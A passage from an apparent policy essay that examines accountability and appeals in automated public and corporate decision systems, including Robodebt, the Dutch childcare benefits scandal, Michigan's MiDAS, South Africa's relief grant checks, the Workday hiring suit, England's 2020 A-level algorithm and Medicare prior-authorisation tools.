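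The government has since announced A$44 million to repair the framework, largely for "human decision-makers" (The Point, 2026). In the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepts the recommendations addressed to the department, including one to give officials fuller records. Fuller records may matter as much as the money, because without them even an official with plenty of time can do little except ask the person to explain everything again.

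### Skills that staff stop using

Reviewers may also get worse at the job as they do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four Polish clinics that had begun using an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations that doctors carried out without the system in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

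All 19 doctors were experienced, so a drop of six percentage points within months is striking. But the study was observational, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing any skill, since people who expect a machine to point things out may search less carefully. Attention would probably be easier to recover than skill. The system may still be worth having, because trials have generally found that doctors detect more growths while using one.

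The study measured how well people spot growths on a screen, so its finding does not transfer easily to moral judgement. Detection rates can be calculated because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. No test can confirm that an assessor gave the right weight to the danger Colin was in, so nobody could compare her accuracy before and after the council adopted its formula. The study still makes Vallor's worry about moral deskilling more plausible, because it suggests that even experts can quickly come to depend on a tool.

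Experiments on sentencing and bail address the moral question more directly. Green describes simulated cases in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. This is a change in how people weigh values, but it happened while they could see the score and may not last. To test this, the council could occasionally ask its assessors to decide cases without the formula, and compare them with assessors elsewhere who have never used one. If Colin's assessor had stopped asking whether he had wandered from home, because the formula has no field for it, the comparison would show that.

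## Who answered when automated welfare systems failed

The unlawful cancellations in Australia's jobseeker system affected fewer than a thousand people. Other automated welfare systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have harmed tens or hundreds of thousands, and one in South Africa may have shut out millions. Courts or inquiries have examined these four larger cases. We can't estimate from them how often automated systems fail, or how often anyone answers for the failures. We know about these cases because they did enough harm to reach a court or an inquiry, and nobody has a list of the systems that worked or of the unnoticed failures.

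### Income averaging

The Australian government set up Robodebt in 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and claimants had declared their earnings on that basis. The tax office had records only of what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme compared the two sets of records and, when people did not supply payslips to explain a difference, spread the tax office's total evenly over the period.

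Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | In work, no benefit | Out of work, on benefit |
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total of A$26,000 is correct, but averaging wrongly assigns A$13,000 of it to the months when he had no job, where it appears as undeclared income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. If he had earned A$1,000 a fortnight in those months, he would have been entitled to only A$100. The system therefore claims back A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

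This is close to what happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme. She told the later royal commission, in evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy, that she had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then become a student. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income from work, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

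Before 2015, officials sometimes used income averaging, but they also looked for other evidence. Robodebt removed most of those checks and left claimants to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

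### Who answered for Robodebt

The people who chose the scheme are known. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, developed it, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, put it forward in the 2015 budget. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of the policy, had advised that this kind of averaging would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled about this, a finding he rejects.

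Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. Claimants often won tribunal appeals, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme stayed in place despite numerous decisions against averaging. These first-level decisions did not bind the department in other cases, so it could drop one person's debt while pursuing everyone else's. The commission later recommended publishing important decisions.

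The Commonwealth Ombudsman was best placed to stop the scheme and investigated it in early 2017. His staff doubted that averaging was legal and drafted a passage about it, but the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, left it out of the published report. He said he had not been able to reach a clear view. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it gave the scheme's supporters an answer to their critics. The government kept using averaging until November 2019, when it conceded Amato's case.

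The Robodebt Royal Commission could demand documents, and it says the government handed over more than 958,000 and 115 witnesses gave evidence. Its July 2023 report criticised ministers and officials by name and referred some of them to other bodies in a sealed chapter. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, and it named two former heads of department. But the available penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion, and an agency cannot demote someone who has left, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) had recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former staff.

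In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commission's head should have stepped aside from that decision because of a conflict of interest. The NACC reversed the decision after a former High Court judge reconsidered the matter, according to Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*. In March 2026 it reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

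The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that such inquiries can force people to answer questions, but a criminal court cannot use the answers against them. So the public got a very full account of what happened partly by giving up the chance to use it in court. Felicity de Somerville, who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

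Victims have had more success recovering money. The government had wrongly recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 people. A 2020 settlement is often valued at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. The victims' lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission showed how much officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. Taxpayers fund both the A$112 million and the A$475 million, which together come to less than A$1,500 for each person with an unlawful debt.

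### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud they had not committed, and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, calls this a prime example of a statistical model used to recover money for the state with no instruction to protect due process. From 2013, the model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that using this factor was discriminatory.

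But a high score only led to a check, and it was the repayment rule that ruined people. Suppose childcare costs a mother €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and she can prove she paid all but €300. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep 97.5 per cent of the benefit, or €9,750, and repay €250. The tax authority demanded the whole €10,000. It said the law left no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had allowed proportionate repayment.

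Officials also made choices that no model required. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used one childminding agency, before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong. The tax authority refused ordinary payment plans to many parents it considered to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The harsh rule would still have ruined families without the model, though perhaps different ones. A proportionate rule would not have spared foreign parents the model's unfair checks, but it would have kept many of the resulting debts small.

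The warnings resemble those in Robodebt. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families from the childminding agency. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020.

In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. This was the heaviest political consequence in any of these cases, but its effect was limited because an election was only two months away and Rutte went on to lead the next government. Some politicians lost more. One junior minister had already resigned in 2019, the economics minister left at once, and the Labour leader gave up his candidacy.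 Prosecutors decided not to pursue a case against the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, a transfer of public money between two public bodies.

The government offered at least €30,000 to each parent it accepted as a victim. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by early 2025 the authorities had accepted about 40,000 of them. Four years after the government fell, many were still waiting to hear how much they would get for their full losses. By then, Palmen had become the junior minister in charge of redress.

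### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013 and, for almost two years, let it determine without human involvement that people had committed fraud. The system looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, the same error that Robodebt made over a longer period. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty could be four times the sum in dispute, so someone accused of taking $1,000 might owe $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

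After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reported in late 2016 that 93 per cent of them were wrong. A larger review in 2017 also included cases in which staff had played some part.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages cover only people accused of fraud, and most claimants were never accused. Some of those cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. Staff may also have handled different kinds of case, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent is not an exact measure of how much their involvement reduced wrong accusations. Still, if nearly half of an agency's fraud accusations are wrong even when staff are involved, it has problems that more human involvement would not fix by itself.

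Michigan replaced the agency's director in 2017. Victims had begun a class action in 2015, and the state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages for a breach of the state constitution anyway. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could claim such damages, and the state paid $20 million to settle the case that year, having already refunded about $20 million. Another lawsuit targeted individual officials and the companies that had supplied the system, and a federal appeals court allowed part of it to proceed in 2019.

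### South Africa's relief grant

Of the four cases, only South Africa's automated checks are still running. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month (about US$23). People must apply online, and the social security agency checks their names against government databases and asks their banks how much money came in that month. Under the rules since 2022, the agency goes by the bank's answer if it conflicts with the databases.

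The bank check treats every deposit as income. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to buy his daughter's school shoes, she is over the limit of R624 and loses the grant for that month. In January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court struck down both checks and the rule that people could apply only online (Twala, 2025). He held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He noted that the databases were out of date, which both sides accepted, and that the agency had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its own reports.

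He also found that the government kept the checks to save money. It estimated that over 18.3 million people qualified, but had budgeted for 10.5 million. When stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. The government cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so the fall does not show how many people the checks wrongly excluded, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the digital process. The applicants cited researchers' 2021 estimate that the system then in use wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible people.

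People wrongly listed as employed in a database could appeal, but could not submit new evidence. The government admitted in the High Court that this made appeals too narrow. Twala wrote that the department and the agency had "totally abdicated their responsibilities" by leaving the Treasury to answer most of the case. A court is a forum in Bovens's sense, but the bodies that ran the system did not fully answer its questions.

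The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. They added that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal and have the information corrected. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier admission. The Treasury estimated that the changes the applicants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year.

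The scale of a welfare system is a good reason to automate it, but does not justify treating a gift as a wage. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, argued that a government that can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies should change the eligibility rules openly. A lower income limit would also exclude people, but voters could see it and object. When people are excluded by an inaccurate check instead, the government saves the same money without having to defend a decision about who is poor enough.

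The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About eight million people receive the SRD grant. Even if Twala's order survives, it provides no back pay for people the checks wrongly rejected and penalises no individual.

### A failure run by people

Britain's Windrush scandal shows that much of this can happen without an algorithm. Many people who had come to Britain from the Caribbean before 1973 had a legal right to stay but no papers to prove it. From 2012 the government's "hostile environment" policy required landlords, employers, banks and hospitals to check people's immigration status. People who had lived in Britain for decades lost jobs, homes and medical treatment, and the Home Office wrongly removed at least 83 from the country. Officials and landlords did most of this with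 ordinary paperwork, and responsibility was spread across many hands.

The Home Office had received warnings from lawyers, MPs and Caribbean governments before newspapers took up the story in 2017 and 2018. Wendy Williams, who led the official review, concluded in 2020 that the harm had been "foreseeable and avoidable". The home secretary, Amber Rudd, resigned in April 2018 over misleading MPs about removal targets, not over the harm.

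| Failure | How long it ran | Heaviest consequences for those in charge | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | Corruption findings against two officials, no prosecutions | Refunds and A$587 million in agreed compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 2005 to 2019 | Government resigned | At least €30,000 per accepted parent |
| MiDAS | 2013 to 2015 | Agency director replaced | Refunds and a $20 million settlement |
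| South African grant | Checks still running | None so far | None so far |
| Windrush | About 2012 to 2018 | Home secretary resigned | Just over £100 million by early 2025 |

Windrush, the human-run case, resembles the others in this table. Officials ignored warnings for years, and victims had to prove their innocence with old documents. Five cases from five legal systems cannot isolate the effect of automation, but they give little support to the idea that algorithms let the people in charge escape accountability. How far those people had to answer for the failures seems to have depended more on whether a forum could demand documents and was willing to use them.

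In Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, legal advice, draft reports, emails and a lawyer's memo revealed who was responsible. A scheme run by caseworkers would produce the same kinds of records, so these cases give little support to the argument, sometimes made by defenders of delegation, that automated systems make it easier to identify who was responsible because they leave records. Investigators could tell from Robodebt's averaging formula that the debts were false, but not who had misled the Ombudsman. The Robodebt commission recommended new standards for documenting important decisions, which suggests it did not think officials could be relied on to keep the records that did identify people.

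Computer records were much more useful for finding the victims. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its files for debts based on averaging, and in 2020 it began refunding people without waiting for them to apply. Michigan could also list the cases that MiDAS had decided. The British government had no list of the people whom landlords and employers had turned away, and in 2010 the Home Office had destroyed thousands of the landing cards that recorded when people arrived. Windrush victims had to come forward and prove their losses one at a time, and some died before the government paid them.

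Automation made the harm grow faster. The press reported in early 2017 that Robodebt was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as staff had previously done in a year. At that rate, each month of delay by the Ombudsman or a minister put tens of thousands more people at risk of a false debt.

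## Whether people can contest decisions about jobs, schooling and medical cover

Robodebt's victims often won their individual appeals while the scheme carried on unchanged. An appeal helps only if the person affected can find out that an algorithm was involved, get reasons, reach someone with the power to change the result, and do all this in time. Job applicants usually cannot meet the first condition, because nobody tells them whether software has scored them.

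### Suing the supplier of hiring software

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none of them, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). He says one rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He suspected that no person had read his application, but suing a hundred employers on that suspicion would have been impractical, so in 2023 he sued Workday.

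US laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and they define an employer to include its agents. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday acts as an agent when an employer lets its software reject some applicants and recommend others, because Workday is then doing part of the employer's job. That would make Workday liable for any discrimination it causes. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed this argument to proceed. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which plays no part in choosing between them.

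Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Mobley can still argue that the tools disproportionately exclude older, Black or disabled applicants, which can be unlawful even without intent. The agent theory matters for accountability because it addresses the problem of many hands. Without it, a supplier could shape decisions at thousands of employers without being held responsible for any of them, while each employer would see only a small part of the pattern.

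On 22 June 2026 Lin let most of the expanded case go ahead. It now includes claims under California law by people who live, and applied for jobs, in other states. Lin accepted these claims for now because the plaintiffs say Workday developed and ran its screening from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She also kept a claim about "proxy indicators", such as gaps in a work history, which could count against people who have been ill. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and told ITPro that its customers keep full control of hiring.

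The dispute in late 2026 is about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people bring the age claim as a group. Anyone who was 40 or older when they applied through Workday since September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that those features scored them.

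The last point may be correct, but it also describes the applicants' difficulty, because they cannot know whether software scored them unless Workday or the employer tells them. Workday's argument about the recruiters is better, since a score that everybody ignored would have harmed nobody. Whether recruiters ignored the scores is a factual question, though the volunteers in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment largely followed strongly biased recommendations.

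Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way. If a tool cut an older applicant's chance of an interview from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, she would expect three interviews instead of five from 100 applications, and could easily attribute the difference to luck. Nearly every employer would reject or ignore her with or without the tool. Detecting the effect would require comparing thousands of applicants of different ages, which the plaintiffs' expert did not do because the data Workday handed over contained no ages.

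Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few people would pay a lawyer to find out why they did not get an interview three years ago.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

School leavers in England knew that an algorithm had set their grades, and they could read how it worked. When Covid-19 closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in every subject. The estimates were generous overall, and Ofqual wanted the results to be comparable with other years. So for all but small classes it set the teachers' grades aside and used only their rankings:

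1. It took the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's class had done better or worse in earlier exams than those pupils had.
3. It gave out the resulting set of grades in order of rank.

In a simplified example, 20 pupils take maths at each of two schools, and neither class needs an adjustment.

| Grade | Past results at Leah's school | Grades for her class | Past results at a stronger school | Grades for its class |
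|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 | 30% | 6 |
| A | 5% | 1 | 30% | 6 |
| B | 25% | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| C | 40% | 8 | 15% | 3 |
| D or lower | 30% | 6 | 0% | 0 |

Leah comes top of her class and her teachers expect her to get an A*. She gets an A because nobody at her school has had an A* in maths for three years. The girl ranked second gets a B, however close behind Leah she was. At the stronger school, the pupil ranked sixth gets an A*. The adjustment in step 2 would help Leah very little, because it depends on the whole class's earlier exam results and she is only one pupil in 20.

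Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of five or fewer because a few past results would have given it almost no information. Private schools have more small classes than state schools, so their pupils kept more of the teachers' generous grades.

As intended, Ofqual's method kept the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years and applied the same rule to every school. But an accurate national spread was no use to Leah, who wanted a place on a particular course.

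The results came out on 13 August, and the model had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades. Leah could not appeal herself, but her school could appeal for her, mainly on the grounds that someone had used the wrong data or broken the procedure. In her case the data were right and the procedure had worked as designed. Two days before the results, the government had promised that pupils could also appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Meanwhile, universities were filling their places.

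Pupils protested outside the education department, and on 17 August the government dropped the model and let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The protesters succeeded in four days because they wanted a different rule, which the government could grant to everyone at once, while a pupil who appealed individually was asking an exam board to find a mistake in one file. People in every constituency had also received disappointing results on the same morning, and the Scottish government had backed down over a similar system the week before.

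As with Australia's home-care tool, everyone was complaining about the same rule. But few algorithms create opposition so quickly. People who lose a benefit get their letters on different days and rarely know one another, and patients on a waiting list may be too ill to protest. The younger liver patients had much the same complaint as Leah about an equally fixed formula, but they waited years.

The protest could not show which grades were right either. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent, far more than pupils could plausibly have improved. Teachers had judged their own pupils without a common standard, so pupils with strict teachers lost out to those with generous ones.

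### Marking essays by machine

Schools and universities now use AI to judge pupils' work. In Massachusetts, the contractor that runs the state's school tests used AI to mark essays in 2025, and about 1,400 of them got the wrong score. A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem while reading her eight- and nine-year-old pupils' essays alongside the preliminary results. The contractor then re-marked the affected essays.

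The number is tiny compared with the roughly 750,000 essays in that year's tests, but it includes only the errors that somebody found. People also marked a tenth of the essays to check the machine, but they had not found the fault. The teacher found it because she saw both the essay and the score before the results were final. A parent who received only the score would have had no reason to object.

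Virginia Tech introduced a more limited use of AI in admissions for students applying to start in 2026. A person and an AI model each score every application essay, and if their scores differ by more than two points out of 12, a second person reads it. The university announced the system publicly. But if the first reader and the model underrate an essay by similar amounts, it gets no second reading, and a rejected applicant would find it very hard to tell that this had happened.

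### nH Predict

Patients in the United States have the strongest rights of appeal in these three fields, and those who appeal usually win. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. Under one form of it, Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the cover instead of paying for care directly. These insurers often require a doctor to get approval before treatment, which is called prior authorisation. In 2024 they decided nearly 53 million requests for approval and denied 7.7 per cent at least in part, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026).

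The best-known lawsuit about algorithms in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It predicts how long a patient will need in a nursing facility by comparing them with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days and rejected his appeal. His family paid about $150,000 for him to stay until he died about a year later, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*. His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

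They allege that the tool in effect set the date payment stopped, that staff risked dismissal if they departed from its predictions, and that they could not show the predictions to patients or doctors who asked. They also allege that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate and that UnitedHealth relied on very few patients appealing. Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, answered that the tool helps people plan care and "is not used to make coverage determinations" (quoted in Thubron, *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*).

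No court has decided which account is true. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of insurers, describes the case's progress. In February 2025 a judge let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which described how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to disclose how it had built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. The families' lawyers may therefore see how the tool works more than three years after Lokken lost his cover. By the autumn the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could become a class action.

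Some findings by public bodies support parts of the complaint. Senate investigators read more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm more than doubled its denial rate for nursing facilities in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. Insurers insisted that people made every final denial, but the investigators described how those people "may have been pressured" to follow a machine's recommendation. Two senators restated these findings in a July letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

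The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, then examined decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024 on requests to enter a nursing facility. According to its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth denied 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent for insurers' own staff and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

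These figures do not test the central allegation, because they are for requests to enter a facility, and Lokken was already in one when he lost his cover. They also do not separate denials that followed an algorithm's prediction from those that did not, and naviHealth's patients may have differed from other contractors' patients.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The families' figure of 90 per cent is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed. They also allege that only 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, or about two in every 1,000. The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't show whether the patients who didn't appeal should have had the care.

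National figures allow a fuller calculation. In 2024 patients appealed 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials and won, at least in part, 80.7 per cent of the time, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Of every 1,000 denials, 115 went to appeal and 93 of those succeeded, while 885 patients never appealed. Assume for now that every successful appeal corrected an error and every failed one did not. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Then

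share of all denials that were wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

The statistics give a and r but not u, and the answer depends mostly on u:

| Share of the 885 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Wrongful denials as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93 | 0.7% |
| 4% | about 130 | 1.0% |
| 50% | about 535 | 4.1% |
| 81%, as among those appealed | about 807 | 6.2% |

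All four rows have the same reversal rate of 81 per cent, but the share of denials that were wrong rises from fewer than one in ten in the first row to four in five in the last.

People who appeal are not typical, so unappealed denials could be wrong more or less often than appealed ones. Doctors are more likely to help when the case is strong, which would make unappealed denials correct more often. But an appeal takes energy and usually a relative or doctor who knows the system. The families' lawyers say in their complaint, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, that the insurer counted on "patients’ impaired conditions, lack of knowledge, and lack of resources". If they are right, many of the worst errors affected people who never appealed.

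A successful appeal doesn't always show that the first decision was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says that doctors' offices often add documents that were missing from the first request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings*. Reversal rates also vary by insurer, from 14 to 86 per cent of appealed rehabilitation denials in HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An insurer that reverses 14 per cent may be making better initial decisions, or may just be less willing to change them.

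To estimate an error rate, someone has to check a random sample of denials against the rules, including those nobody appealed. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), HHS OIG did this with 250 requests that 15 large insurers had denied during one week of June 2019. It found that 13 per cent had met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points each way.

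That corresponds to the second row of the table. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but it shows that a reversal rate of 81 per cent could come from a system in which 87 per cent of denials are correct. Such a system would still do harm, because 13 per cent of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would be more than 500,000 wrongful refusals.

The nursing-facility figures are more worrying. Patients appealed 18 per cent of those denials and insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials appealed, so on the same assumption at least 17 per cent of all the denials were wrong. Allowing for AHIP's point about missing documents could lower this figure, but the earlier review found cases where insurers had asked for more documents although the existing records were enough. A 95 per cent reversal rate is at least a good reason to check a random sample of the denials that patients didn't appeal.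 The same limit applies to the review figures for Australia's home-care tool.

Since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons for each denial and publish their denial, appeal and reversal rates, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High*. The reasons should help patients appeal, but the published rates will have the same gap as KFF's. Even a successful appeal can come too late. A patient who wins after three weeks has spent that time in a hospital bed or at home without the rehabilitation her doctor ordered, and she may not regain the muscle she lost.

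### WISeR: paying contractors when they deny

In January 2026 the government extended prior authorisation to parts of traditional Medicare, which had rarely used it. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, is a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain. In each state a private company uses AI to review the authorisation requests. Officials have reason to worry about waste, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

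The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when they deny a request. Much of what the public knows about this comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the records. EFF puts the companies' share at up to 20 per cent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at 25 per cent. A company gets nothing for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal, and a poor score for speed and accuracy reduces its payments by 5 to 10 per cent, as EFF found in the programme's reporting guide.

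These penalties are small compared with the incentive to deny claims. Suppose a company gets 20 per cent of the savings and wrongly denies ten patients a $1,000 injection. If one patient appeals and wins, the company earns $200 for each of the other nine, or $1,800. With the largest quality penalty, it still earns $1,620. If it had approved all ten, it would have earned nothing. Medicare's actuary warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

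According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay. But those clinicians work for companies that profit from denials. The quality scores and the loss of payment after an appeal give the companies some reason to correct the algorithm, but they would have a stronger reason if CMS paid them the same fee whatever the decision.

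The published figures on denials are partial. According to EFF, two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more than it approved. In Texas, officials and the company estimated that 62 per cent of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. These figures don't measure how many denials were wrong. Officials chose these services because they considered them prone to waste, so the denial rate would be expected to be higher than for ordinary care.

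There is better evidence that the companies were slow. CMS expected an answer within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days. CMS ordered Virtix to produce a plan to correct its delays. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was finished, but doctors there still complained of waiting weeks for a reply. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington whose back pain left him unable to walk, waited three weeks for a denial and another four to get it reversed, and the statistics would count his case as a successful appeal.

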